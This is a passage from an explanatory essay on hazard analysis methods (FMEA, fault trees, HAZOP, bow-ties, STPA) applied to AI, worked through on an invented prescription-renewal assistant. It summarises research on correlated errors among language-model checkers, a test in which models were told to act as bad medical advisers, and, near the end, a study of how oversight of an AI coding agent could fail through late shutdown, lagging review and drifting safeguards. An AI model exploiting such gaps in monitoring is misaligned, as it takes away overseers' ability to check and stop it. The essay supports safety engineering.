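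Jagadeesh and colleagues tested one kind of pressure by telling their models to act as a bad medical adviser. On five health tests, the comparison model's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the score of the model with extra training fell from 0.455 to 0.336, less than half as much. But the test used a fixed instruction, and a determined person would keep trying new ones until one worked.

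Yudkowsky recommends designing systems that depend on fewer assumptions. For example, storing only a scrambled version of each password, which the computer can check against but a thief can't easily reverse, is safer than finding better places to hide the password file. He also prefers a list of permitted actions to a list of forbidden ones. If the company behind the prescription assistant left sedatives off the approved list, it would not have to assume that the model can spot a liar.

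The dialogue argues largely by analogy with computer security, and it concedes that a clever attacker can't exploit a system with no bad states. If training removed every bad state, the argument would no longer apply, but tests can't establish that it has. In practice, the proposed remedy, a list of permitted actions, also suits a narrow product much better than a general chatbot whose users may ask for anything.

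### A well-behaved model in a larger system

Even a perfectly trained model, one that never made a harmful choice given what it knew, could contribute to an accident, as parts of the Mars Polar Lander probably did without malfunctioning. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that the same humanoid robot poses quite different risks in a care home and in a factory. In the care home it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, while in the factory maintenance staff are probably most at risk.

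Other systems and organisations add risks too. Koopman and Widen describe a group of robotaxis that became stranded when the crowd at a concert elsewhere overloaded the phone network. They also consider the effect of robotaxis drawing passengers away from buses and trains, which are far safer than cars. More people could die travelling to work even if every robotaxi drove as well as a human.

The prescription assistant could correctly refer a patient with epilepsy to a doctor, but if nobody read the doctor's inbox over a holiday, the patient could run out of medicine. Pharmacists who find that the assistant is nearly always right might stop checking its renewals. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that AI safety should also include social harms such as bias. Some of these harms would not show up in any single decision. If the assistant referred patients with poor English slightly more often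 than others, each referral might look prudent, and only a comparison of thousands would reveal the pattern.

A defender of the argument could reply that the function should belong to the whole service, not just the model. A service that reliably ensures no patient runs out of medicine or gets the wrong one is safe from those harms more or less by definition. But to build such a service, somebody has to work out how a patient could run out, which means asking about inboxes, holidays and pharmacists. That work is hazard analysis, so the premise can be true without making hazard analysis unnecessary.

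### Learning from use

The best reply on behalf of AI developers is that hazard analysts can't foresee everything either, so it may be better to release a system gradually, to a few users or with limited powers, and fix problems as they appear. McDermid and colleagues describe the safety work of the leading AI developers in roughly these terms, as a cycle of testing and refinement, and suggest calling it "evolutionary thinking".

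Car engineers also learn from use. Reichenbächer and colleagues explain that under ISO 21448, before releasing its cars, a company must set up a process for monitoring them on the road. Engineers hope to find, catalogue and fix the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that this may not work if there are very many triggers and each is rare. A company could fix every trigger it knew about and still lack the money to find enough of the others.

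*Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (Dietterich, 2025) makes a more careful case for learning from use. Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, wants organisations to count anomalies and near misses because these can reveal new ways to fail before anyone gets hurt. Some near misses are hard to detect. If a pedestrian jumps out of a car's way, the car may record that it kept the required two metres' distance, even though it did so only because the pedestrian jumped. Similarly, a pharmacist might notice a bad prescription renewal and phone the clinic, so that the patient comes to no harm. Unless somebody counts that call as a near miss, the company won't learn from it.

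Dietterich also argues that design is never finished. An organisation should be "poised to adapt", a phrase he takes from the safety researcher David Woods, and keep its design process on standby so that it can restart when conditions change. He acknowledges that no method can guarantee to detect everything new, and that general-purpose AI has no defined conditions of use except in narrow applications. His proposal still starts from a list of known hazards, because engineers can measure how close a system came to a dangerous state only if they have already defined that state.

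Learning from use is a reasonable policy when mistakes are small, quick to show up and easy to reverse. The company could use it to improve the wording of the assistant's questions, or to decide how often to refer people who use a nasal spray for hay fever. If the assistant makes a mistake with a hay fever patient, the patient will notice the symptoms and call the clinic. Having a doctor review every renewal at first, as in Utah, lets a company safely learn more things this way, because the doctor can catch a serious mistake before it reaches the patient.

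Waiting for injuries after launch is not a reasonable way to find out which medicines damage a fetus. The harm is permanent and may take months to appear, and by then the assistant could have made the same mistake in every clinic that uses it. Withdrawing a software update would not undo an injury. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says humanity needs to "avoid irrecoverable mistakes", and the same applies to a pharmacy. The company should identify those medicines before launch and block their renewal without a recent pregnancy test, however good the model's judgement seems.

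Training would still be useful alongside that rule. A patient who takes a different medicine might mention, while asking about opening hours, that she has felt sick every morning this week. A well-trained model has a fair chance of asking her the right question, even if nobody thought to write a rule for her case.

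## Hazard analysis that starts from failures and deviations

Engineers in older industries use hazard analysis to find dangerous cases before launch. They go through a design piece by piece and ask the same questions about each piece. If they only asked staff what might go wrong, the answers would probably depend on who was in the room and what had worried them lately. Four common methods of hazard analysis are failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), fault trees, hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) and bow-tie diagrams. In all four, analysts trace harm back to a part that fails or a step that departs from the designers' plan.

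### Failure mode and effects analysis

The US military published a procedure for FMEA in 1949, when its equipment had so many parts that it was hard to tell which breakdowns mattered most. Engineers later used it on the space shuttle and in nuclear power plants. As Rismani and colleagues describe it, a team lists each function of a part or process and asks how it could go wrong. For each of these "failure modes", the team writes down the effect, the cause and any existing way to detect it.

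The team then scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 on how severe its effect is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. A detection score of 10 means that the failure will almost certainly go unnoticed. Multiplying the three scores gives a "risk priority number". The output is a table of failure modes, with recommended actions for those with the highest numbers.

A team can take some failure modes from experience with similar systems. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) lists fifteen for products built on large language models (LLMs). One of them, calling the wrong software tool, is in the last row of the table below. The table covers part of the prescription assistant's work, and its scores are invented.

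| Step and failure mode | Effect | Cause | Existing check | Severity × occurrence × detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the record: treats a stopped medicine as current | Patient takes a drug that could now kill them | The hospital's note is in a scanned letter | Pharmacist sees only what pharmacies have dispensed | 9 × 3 × 7 | 189 |
| Decide: refers an eligible patient to a doctor | Patient waits and misses several doses | The assistant treats any mention of tiredness as a side effect | Staff review referrals once a month | 5 × 8 × 5 | 200 |
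| Send the renewal: calls the wrong tool and reissues an old dose | Patient takes too much or too little | Two tools have similar names | Pharmacist notices the change of dose | 7 × 2 × 3 | 42 |

A team that followed the numbers would deal with the needless referrals before the error that could kill someone. The scores are ordinal, meaning they rank things without measuring the distance between them. A 9 for severity is worse than a 5, but multiplying the scores treats it as 1.8 times as bad, which nobody has shown. The ranking is also fragile. If the team had given the first row a 10 for severity, its number would have been 210, and it would have come first.

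The needless referrals might still deserve attention first. Suppose an occurrence score of 3 means one request in 10,000 and a score of 8 means one in 100. The referrals would then be a hundred times as common as the other error, even though 8 is less than three times 3, and the missed doses could add up to more harm. To decide, the team would need the actual frequencies and an estimate of how often missed doses lead to serious illness, neither of which is in the risk priority number.

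A simple precaution is to examine every row with a high severity score, whatever its risk priority number. In 2019 the American and German car-industry associations dropped that number from their joint FMEA handbook and replaced it with tables that give severity the most weight. The rest of the method works without the number. For example, the first row alone is enough reason to check whether the assistant can read scanned letters.

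### Fault trees

FMEA usually considers one failure at a time, but some accidents happen only when several failures combine. Bell Telephone Laboratories devised fault trees in the early 1960s for the Minuteman nuclear missile, to work out which combinations of faults could cause an accidental launch.

The analyst starts with a single event to prevent, called the top event, and asks what could directly cause it. The analyst then asks the same about each cause until reaching basic events, which are simple enough to estimate. The analyst joins causes with an "or" gate if any one of them is enough, and with an "and" gate if they must all happen. The finished diagram shows which combinations of basic events lead to the top event and, if the analyst has probabilities for the basic events, how likely the top event is.

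For the prescription assistant, the top event could be that a pharmacy receives a renewal for a patient who should have seen a doctor. If the company has added a second check, two things must happen: the assistant wrongly approves the request, and the second check misses the error. Suppose that, among requests that should go to a doctor, the first has a probability of 0.02 and the second 0.05. If they are independent, the analyst can multiply them:

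0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

One such request in a thousand would get through. But suppose the second check is a similar language model. The company measured its 5% miss rate on all the requests that should go to a doctor, and most of those are easy. The requests that fool the assistant are the difficult ones, and a similar model is likely to find them difficult for the same reasons. If it misses 60% of the assistant's errors, the calculation changes:

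0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012

That is twelve times as many. The second check still catches two errors in five, but a company that relied on the first calculation would badly overestimate its safety.

The shared cause can also lie outside both models, as when a hospital's note never reaches the patient's record. An analyst should draw the missing note as a separate branch that reaches the top event without passing through the "and" gate. If missing notes cause both checks to fail in five of every thousand such requests, the probability of the top event is at least 0.005, however good the models are.

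### How often AI checks fail together

Developers often use one language model to check another, so the size of this effect matters. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study two models that judge the same claims. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, they both accept the same false claim at this rate:

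p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the rate for independent errors, and the second is what the correlation adds. With rates of 0.02 and 0.05, a correlation of 0.36 gives 0.012, the same figure as in the fault tree. 0.36 is also the average correlation that Gorbett and colleagues found between models of the same family, using one method of reading a model's verdict from its internal activity. Between models of different families, the average was 0.26, which would lower the assistant's figure only to about 0.009.

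In their own tests of 15 models, pairing models from different families made even less difference. Pairs from the same family accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time, and mixed pairs 8.9%. With another method of reading the verdicts, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. But these models made many errors, so about half of the overlap would have happened by chance. In the prescription example, by contrast, correlation accounts for 0.011 of the 0.012. A less similar checker may therefore help an accurate system more than these averages suggest.

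Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Kohli estimates that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. An answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and people were divided on many items, so some of these errors are debatable.

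Models also share errors on exam questions, which have clearer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. (This is a different quantity from the 60% of missed errors in the fault tree.) More accurate models had more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

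Measuring models two at a time may also understate the risk that they all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All the models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. The exact ratio is uncertain because 17 is a small number and a mistake in the answer key would look like a universal failure.

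For the prescription company, where a check gets its information matters at least as much as who built it. A pharmacist who phones the patient may learn about the hospital stay, while a second model from another company would read the same incomplete record. The company should also test each check on the assistant's actual errors, which doctors can find by reviewing a sample of the assistant's approvals.

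Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test for shared errors when nobody has time to work out the right answers. The company gives each model two statements of which exactly one must be true, such as "this prescription is active" and "this prescription is not active". If both models accept both statements, they share an error, because both have accepted the false one. The test will not catch a shared error if both models accept only the false statement.

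### HAZOP

HAZOP came from the chemical industry, where H. G. Lawley described it in 1974. In a chemical plant, a reaction can run too hot or a tank can overfill even when every valve is intact. A HAZOP team therefore looks for ways the plant could depart from the designers' intention, whether or not a part has broken.

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) sets out the steps. The company brings together people who know the system's design, operation and maintenance. They divide the system into elements and agree what each should do. They then combine short guidewords with the attributes of each element, such as "no" with "flow" or "more" with "pressure", and ask what each combination would mean. If a combination could cause trouble, they record its causes, consequences and possible remedies in a table.

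The intention of the assistant's renewal step might be to send the pharmacy one renewal, for 90 days of the same medicine at the current dose, before the patient's supply runs out. Four guidewords give the following results:

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No renewal reaches the pharmacy | The pharmacy's software rejects the message without an alert | Patient runs out of medicine | Require a receipt, and alert staff if none arrives |
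| More | The pharmacy receives two renewals | Patient asks by phone and again on the website | Patient has twice the intended supply | Block a second renewal while the first is open |
| Late | The renewal arrives after the last tablet | Patient asks on the last day, before a public holiday | A patient with epilepsy may have a seizure | Remind patients ten days ahead |
| Other than | The renewal is for a different dose | A specialist changed the dose last week | Patient takes too much or too little | Check the dose with the specialist's clinic |

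An engineer testing the model's decisions would probably miss the "late" row, because the assistant made the right decision and all the software worked. They would probably miss the "more" row too, because each renewal is correct by itself. Neither problem would lower the assistant's score on a benchmark.

### Bow-tie diagrams

Long tables are useful to analysts, but the people who run a system also need to know which safeguards they are responsible for. Bow-tie diagrams became popular in the oil industry in the 1990s, after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

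The analyst writes a dangerous event in the middle of the page, its possible causes on the left and its possible consequences on the right. Lines connect each cause to the event and the event to each consequence, so the diagram looks like a bow tie. The analyst marks the barriers that should prevent the event on the left-hand lines and those that should limit the harm on the right-hand lines, often adding the name of the person who maintains each barrier.

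For the assistant, the middle of the bow-tie could be "a patient has a valid renewal for a medicine that is no longer right for them". Leveson and Thomas would call this a hazard, although people who draw bow-ties usually keep that word for the source of danger, which here is the medicine. The approved list and the second check would go on the left, and the pharmacist's review on the right. The diagram can mislead in the same way as multiplying probabilities, because three barriers on a line look independent even if they all rely on the same patient record.

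### Attempts on machine-learning systems

Proposals to use these methods on AI are more common than actual use. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025), for example, lists both FMEA and HAZOP among its strategies for systems built on language models. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) argues that any product with a machine-learning component should have a hazard analysis, but reports that developers rarely adopt FMEA or STPA.

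Qi and colleagues tried HAZOP on an underwater robot that uses a camera and a trained vision model to find its dock. They analysed the whole robot, then the process of developing the model, then the model's internal layers. They also added guidewords such as "incomplete" and "perturbed", the latter for data that an attacker has altered.

The analysis of the whole robot gave concrete results. For instance, if no data arrives from the camera, the robot may drift off course, and an acoustic guidance system could serve as a backup. The entries for development were also fairly specific, and included people labelling the training images wrongly. The entries for the model's internals were vague. One deviation was "imprecise extracting" of features, its consequence was "wrong outputs", and the suggested remedy was to use deeper layers. This may be because nobody specified what each layer should do,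 so analysts had little to compare its behaviour with. The paper illustrates the method but does not test whether the hazards it lists occur in practice.

A checklist called CV-HAZOP has better evidence behind it. Analysts used guidewords to find conditions that make images hard for computers to interpret, such as reflections and transparent objects. *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* describes more than 1,000 entries in the checklist. Several algorithms for judging depth from paired images did significantly worse in areas that the checklist marked as difficult, and existing test sets contained few such areas. The hazard analysis therefore also improved the evidence about function, by showing that good scores came mostly from easy pictures. However, the work was slow: the original analysis took a year to cover 884 combinations of guidewords and parameters.

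*Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (Zendel, Huemer and colleagues, 2023) extends the checklist to LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Car makers often add LiDAR in case the camera fails, but both sensors depend on light. Five experts listed 136 conditions that could affect LiDAR, each linked to a known problem for cameras. The researchers then examined recordings from real roads. When glare had spoiled the camera image, the LiDAR data were also degraded in about 8% of frames, compared with about 68% when the cause was fog or spray. LiDAR is therefore a good backup in glare but a poor one in fog or spray, and a single correlation between the two sensors would hide this difference. Two language models could likewise make fairly independent errors on drug interactions but fail together on scanned letters.

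### When the system has no clear parts or purpose

These successes came from systems with a well-defined task. A general-purpose language model is harder to analyse, partly because its parts are hard to identify. Some practitioners interviewed by Rismani and colleagues could imagine an FMEA of a product's features or of the steps in training, but dividing up the model itself seemed much harder. One researcher explained that a large model's functions are spread throughout it, so "the boundaries are not there anymore".

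The probabilities in a fault tree are also harder to estimate for a language model than for a mechanical part. An engineer can estimate how often a type of valve sticks by counting past failures under similar conditions, but a language model's error rate depends on what people ask it and may change when its developer updates it. The 0.02 in the fault tree might be accurate for patients at one clinic and far too low at a hospital that treats rarer diseases.

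HAZOP needs a clear intention, and "answer the user's question helpfully" is too broad to be much use. The guide word "other than" would cover every wrong answer to every question. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016) warns that the results may be questionable when a study's boundary is too vast or poorly defined. Ziosi and colleagues describe a proposal to analyse "aspects" of a general-purpose model, such as its capabilities and areas of knowledge, instead of its parts. This gives analysts something to work through, but an aspect such as knowledge of chemistry has no specified behaviour to deviate from.

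The company behind the prescription assistant can avoid much of this difficulty by analysing its product and treating the model as one part that might give any answer. Its engineers can ask what would happen if the model output the wrong dose, and who would notice, without knowing why it would do so.

They would still have to question the design itself. Qi and colleagues point out that HAZOP assumes problems arise only from deviations from the design intent. The assistant's designers intended it to supply 90 days of medicine at a time, which for some drugs is enough for a fatal overdose. A thoughtful team might notice the danger to a suicidal patient anyway, but the guideword "more" would prompt them to ask only about supplies of more than 90 days.

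## Hazard analysis that starts from unsafe control

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is one way to question the design itself. Analysts start with the outcomes the system must never produce. They then examine each command that people and machines give within the system and ask when it could lead to one of those outcomes, even if carried out as the designers intended.

### Safety as a problem of control

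In most older methods, analysts divide a system into parts, study them separately and combine the results. According to Leveson and Thomas, this works only if the parts operate independently, behave the same way alone as they do together and have no feedback loops between them, and if analysts can examine the interactions two at a time. Systems with a lot of software often don't meet these conditions.

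A car rental company in coastal Washington state once fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars during crossings. Nobody could drive them off in port, and the ferries had to wait for tow trucks. The device and the ferries had both worked, and an engineer studying either one alone would have had little reason to think of the other.

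Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system, and that accidents happen when nothing enforces the necessary constraints on how the parts behave. She calls that enforcement "control", which covers commands and the feedback about their effects. A controller may be a thermostat, a pilot, a manager or a regulator. Analysts don't assume that anyone obeys a controller's commands, since even pilots sometimes have good reason to disregard air traffic control.

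*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (USENIX, 2024) lists four things a controller needs, drawn from the early control theorist W. Ross Ashby: a goal, a way to act on the process, a model of the process and a way to observe it. The model can be a pilot's mental picture or a few stored numbers. If the model is wrong, a controller that works perfectly can still give a dangerous command.

Poor feedback can also make a part seem faulty. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The simulator didn't reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft stops. Without that cue, pilots pressed the brakes harder and for longer. Adding the dip to the software would solve the problem, which stronger pedals would only have hidden.

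### STPA on the prescription assistant

STPA has four steps. Analysts choose the losses and hazards to prevent, map who controls what, find the unsafe commands, and work out what could cause each one.

The prescription assistant's loss and two hazards stay the same. Here, a "wrong renewal" is a valid renewal for a medicine that is no longer right for the patient, and a "lapse" is a supply that runs out with no valid prescription to replace it.

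The map is called a control structure. Commands run down it and feedback runs up. In the invented service, the company's clinical safety team is at the top. It sets the list of approved medicines and the assistant's questions, and reviews referrals once a month. Below it, the assistant sends renewals to the pharmacist or refers patients to a doctor, using the patient's record and answers as feedback. The doctor can start, stop or change a medicine by writing in the record. The pharmacist dispenses or withholds the medicine after checking what pharmacies have dispensed before. The process they are all trying to control, the patient taking the medicine, is at the bottom.

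This map already shows two problems. A pharmacist who refuses a renewal cannot tell the assistant, so it may renew the same medicine next time. When a doctor stops a medicine, the order goes into the record but not to the pharmacist, who may be about to dispense the medicine.

Next, the analysts check each command for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular context. A command can be unsafe in four ways, which the table shows for "renew".

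| Form | Unsafe version of "renew" | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The assistant does not renew an eligible patient's epilepsy medicine when no doctor can respond before it runs out | Lapse |
| Given | The assistant renews a medicine that a hospital has stopped | Wrong renewal |
| Wrong time or order | The assistant renews a medicine before the result of a pending blood test reaches the record | Wrong renewal |
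| Wrong duration | The renewal of a medicine that can harm a fetus stays valid after the patient becomes pregnant | Wrong renewal |

Each entry describes the patient's true situation. "The assistant renews a medicine because it has an old record" would be a poor entry because it names one cause and might keep the analysts from looking for others. The analysts also keep an entry even when a safeguard exists. The pharmacist may well catch the renewal of a stopped medicine, but the assistant still should not renew it.

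The last row applies "wrong duration" to a renewal, which the assistant sends in an instant. Leveson and Thomas use that category only for commands that last, such as steady pressure on a brake. The permission that the renewal creates lasts for months, though, so the row makes sense if the command is to keep that permission in force. Analysts who prefer to treat "renew" as instantaneous would look for a separate command that ends the permission, and they would find the same gap, because the design has no "cancel" command.

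The "given" form also covers commands that are wrong only in amount, such as a 90-day supply for a patient at risk of suicide. This command doesn't fit either hazard on the list, because the medicine is right for the patient and the supply has not run out. Leveson and Thomas treat such a mismatch as a sign that a hazard may be missing. The analysts should add the hazard that a patient at risk of overdose has a dangerous amount of medicine at home.

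Leveson and Thomas call the four forms "provably complete", but that doesn't mean a team will think of every context in which renewing is unsafe. A team without a pharmacist or a doctor might never think of the blood test.

### An accident in which nothing fails

In the fourth step, the analysts explain how an unsafe command could happen. Suppose a woman takes a blood-pressure medicine that can raise her blood potassium to a dangerous level. The company's rule lets the assistant renew it if she has had a normal potassium result in the past year. She had one eight months ago, and yesterday she had blood drawn for a new test.

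At 9.00 she asks for a renewal and the assistant reads her record. At 9.20 the laboratory adds the new result, which is dangerously high. At 9.30 she finishes answering the questions truthfully, and the assistant renews the medicine. The pharmacist sees the same tablets the patient has collected for years and dispenses them at noon. Her doctor opens the result the next morning.

The laboratory reported on time, the doctor read the result within a day, the assistant followed its rule, and the pharmacist made the usual checks. Each would pass a test against their own specification. But the patient has a new supply of a medicine that could kill her, because the assistant's information was half an hour old and nobody had specified how recent it must be.

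The analysts then check the rest of the loop for other explanations. The assistant's rules might treat a missing result as a normal one. The laboratory might send results only to the doctor's inbox, so they never reach the record. The assistant might correctly refer the patient to a doctor while the pharmacy's software issues an automatic refill. Or the doctor might stop the medicine in time, but the patient might keep taking tablets left at home.

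### The resulting constraints

Analysts turn each hazard or unsafe command around to get a safety constraint. Leveson and Thomas advise them not to write a particular solution into it, since the engineers may find a better one. For the assistant, the constraints include the following:

- The assistant must not renew a medicine while a test result that could rule it out is pending.
- The assistant must not send a renewal based on a record that has changed since the assistant read it.
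- If new information makes a renewal wrong, the pharmacist must learn of it before dispensing the medicine, or the patient before taking the next dose.
- A patient must not run out of an essential medicine while waiting for a test result or a doctor.
- The assistant must not renew more medicine than a patient at risk of overdose can safely keep at home.

Checking the record for changes would have stopped the 9.30 renewal, but not if the result had arrived at 9.31. The company therefore also needs a way to reach the pharmacist and the patient after a renewal.

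The constraints can also conflict. If a patient has two tablets left and a test result is three days away, the assistant can't both wait for the result and prevent a lapse. The company could have a doctor authorise a few days' supply in such cases. Finding this conflict during the analysis is much better than leaving the assistant to settle it one patient at a time.

### Google's experience

Google first used STPA in 2020, to prevent failures of its online services. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) quotes Google's published account of a pilot in which two engineers, working part time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a good result for a small effort. But the number of preventable incidents is Google's own estimate, and the pilot doesn't show whether the same engineers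 could have found the defects with another method.

A 2021 outage at Google, described in a USENIX article, resembles the potassium case. A tool monitored how much computing capacity each internal service used and reduced the quota of any service that consistently used less than its share. The tool received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, and it calculated a new quota well below what the service needed. The system held the change for several weeks so that someone could step in, but it never notified anyone. When the waiting period ended, the tool cut the quota and caused a major outage.

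Engineers had put a lot of work into the calculation and much less into the figures that went into it. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that this is common, and that most software developers design the path of commands carefully but spend little or no time on feedback. The outage also shows why it helps to define a hazard as a state, since the engineers had weeks to notice and cancel the pending change.

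Explaining an outage is easier than predicting one, so a case in which engineers used STPA before launch is more persuasive. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) analyses a design for showing road closures on Google Maps. The software received regular lists of closed roads, compared each list with the one before, and sent only the differences to the map. Suppose 25th Street first appeared on the second list, but the update failed to reach the map. The third list would also include 25th Street, so the software would find no difference and never resend the update, and drivers would continue to see an open road.

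The software relied on the map matching the previous list, but it got no feedback from the map. In *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, an episode of Google's podcast The Prodcast, Klein says that reviewers had approved the design. He then asked the developers for an hour and a half of their time, and together they found about three gaps. Klein and colleagues estimate that the analysis took 26 hours of engineers' time, compared with months to fix the flaw after launch.

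Their slides say that "no component failed" in this case. That is a little overstated, because the problem starts when a request to update the map fails. An FMEA with a row for failed requests might also have found it. STPA added a reason to ask how the software would check that the map was right.

Google's engineers also changed the method. Jeffrey Snover, a senior engineer at the company, says in The Prodcast that the version Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) suits nuclear plants and aircraft carriers, where engineers must deal with every scenario they find. Google's teams rank the fixes partly by cost and may start with those that remove most of the problems cheaply. This is sensible for maps, but a company that renews prescriptions would need to be more careful, because a scenario that is expensive to fix may be one that kills someone.

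STPA has been hard to spread even inside Google. Holthaus writes that only about half the people who registered for a three-day workshop attended, and most of those never tried the method on their own systems. Software engineers found the Mars Polar Lander example interesting but didn't see what it had to do with their work, so the trainers switched to examples from Google. Drawing a control structure at the right level of detail takes practice and usually an expert's help. A small company could probably draw a rough one for its prescription assistant in an afternoon, but beginners probably won't produce a complete analysis.

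All these accounts come from people who promote STPA at Google. They report finding "hundreds of scenarios", with each analysis taking only weeks, but they don't report how many of those scenarios would have caused an outage.

### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA, in every evaluation comparing it with older methods (fault trees, HAZOP and a variant of FMEA), found all the causes they found and many more, often involving software and no failure. They add that it took much less time and money. In some evaluations, an accident had already happened but the analysts didn't know about it, and only those using STPA found its cause.

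Theory gives good reason to expect some advantage from STPA, because its analysts consider failed parts as one cause of unsafe commands. In principle, they can find what an FMEA team would find, as well as cases like the potassium result. The evaluations with a hidden accident are also the right kind of test, because the analysts can't use hindsight.

Still, Leveson invented STPA, and for details she and Thomas refer readers to presentations at MIT workshops on the method. The handbook doesn't say how many evaluations there were, how experienced each team was or how the evaluators counted causes. A longer list also isn't always better, since a team could write twenty scenarios about the same stale record. The examples from Google support the claim that STPA finds problems of a different kind, but the claim that it never missed anything deserves more caution.

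STPA has weaknesses too. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure doesn't usually show purely physical relationships, such as how close two parts are or how a fire would spread. The basic method also doesn't produce probabilities. After an STPA, the prescription company would know that a late test result can lead to a wrong renewal, but not whether this happens to one patient a year or one a day. To find out, it would have to count how often results arrive after a record is read but before the prescription is renewed. A fault tree would then be a reasonable way to use those numbers.

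### STPA on AI systems

Most published uses of STPA on AI are demonstrations. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies the method to AI systems with narrow tasks, using case studies in which unsafe commands lead to losses. In an early application to frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models, Mylius found that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss.

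In these cases, much of the analysis concerns what surrounds the model, so analysts can treat the model as a single controller without dividing it into parts.

### An AI developer as the system

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) treat the AI developer itself as the system. They consider a company whose engineers use an AI agent to write and change the company's own code. Their main concern is "loss of control", meaning that people can no longer reliably check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

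Developers don't publish a complete description of how they supervise such agents, so the researchers put together a hypothetical, generic developer from public documents, including the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reports on particular models, and laws such as California's SB 53. They gave it a reasonable set of safeguards. Automated monitors read the agents' work, people review code before it goes into use, and some agents run in sandboxes, closed-off environments that limit what they can do.

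Carlucci and colleagues decided against older methods such as fault trees and bow-ties because these need a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. They also could not estimate probabilities, because there has been no catastrophic loss of control to base a rate on. They instead used three methods, each for a different question.

Analysts use the first method, systems-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA), to check a description of a system before the details exist. They look for commands without an owner, controllers without feedback, and controllers whose roles conflict. Carlucci and colleagues recorded about 50 items concerning completeness and consistency. These included missing safeguards and questions about whether a safeguard is adequate, such as whether human reviewers can keep up with the volume of new code.

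The documents were fairly detailed about monitoring and access controls, but much less so about who decides policy. They named nobody to carry out four actions:

- maintaining the policy on what the AI may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing quarterly summaries of it
- pausing or restricting a model if the company loses confidence in it
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

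SB 53 requires some of this work, so outsiders should be able to check who does it. Carlucci and colleagues don't claim that nobody does it, and a company may have assigned all four tasks without saying so publicly.

They also found that a senior safety officer can widen deployment by allowing temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but that the documents name no one with the matching power to narrow it. In their own table of controllers, however, the same officer can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment when making decisions about scaling. The gap is clearer for a model that is already in use and starts to look dangerous, because the documents mention a power to pause it but not who holds that power. The prescription company should likewise be able to say who can take a medicine off the approved list on a Sunday.

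For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues used a simple control structure with an oversight team, a software engineer, the AI agent and the company's code. One unsafe command is a shutdown that the oversight team issues too late. This can happen even when everyone does their job. Developers who give a figure say human review begins about 30 minutes after an agent finishes a session, and the agent can do a great deal before then. The team may also spot the problem promptly but have to wait for approval to act.

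A language model generated about 250 scenarios, which the researchers checked, and a second instance of the model grouped them into about 30 general types. The researchers warn that using a model may have skewed which scenarios they considered and that the list is not complete.

The third method, the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), was used to examine whether good safeguards could wear away. Analysts map the activities that make up normal work and look for ways small, ordinary variations could combine to cause harm. Carlucci and colleagues found four patterns.

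The first is drift. Over several months, a company grants exceptions to its access rules, removes alerts that have never caught anything, and keeps its review rules unchanged as the amount of AI-written code grows. Each decision is reasonable by itself. But the same pressures, such as wanting to work faster and being tired of false alarms, loosen all the safeguards at once. A problem that gets past one safeguard is then more likely to get past the others, much as when two similar models share an error.

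A second pattern can appear suddenly, when the company upgrades the agent but keeps monitors that it adjusted for the old one. The third develops more slowly, as the agent writes more of the code and tests and its habits become the standard by which people and monitors judge its later work. In the fourth, a reviewer reads the agent's explanation of a change before the change itself, and so tends to check whether the code matches the explanation rather than whether the code is a good idea.

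The prescription company could drift similarly. After a quiet year, it might add medicines to the approved list, drop a question that patients nearly always answer with "no", and review referrals every three months instead of every month. A patient whom that question would have protected would then depend on other safeguards that had also been weakened.

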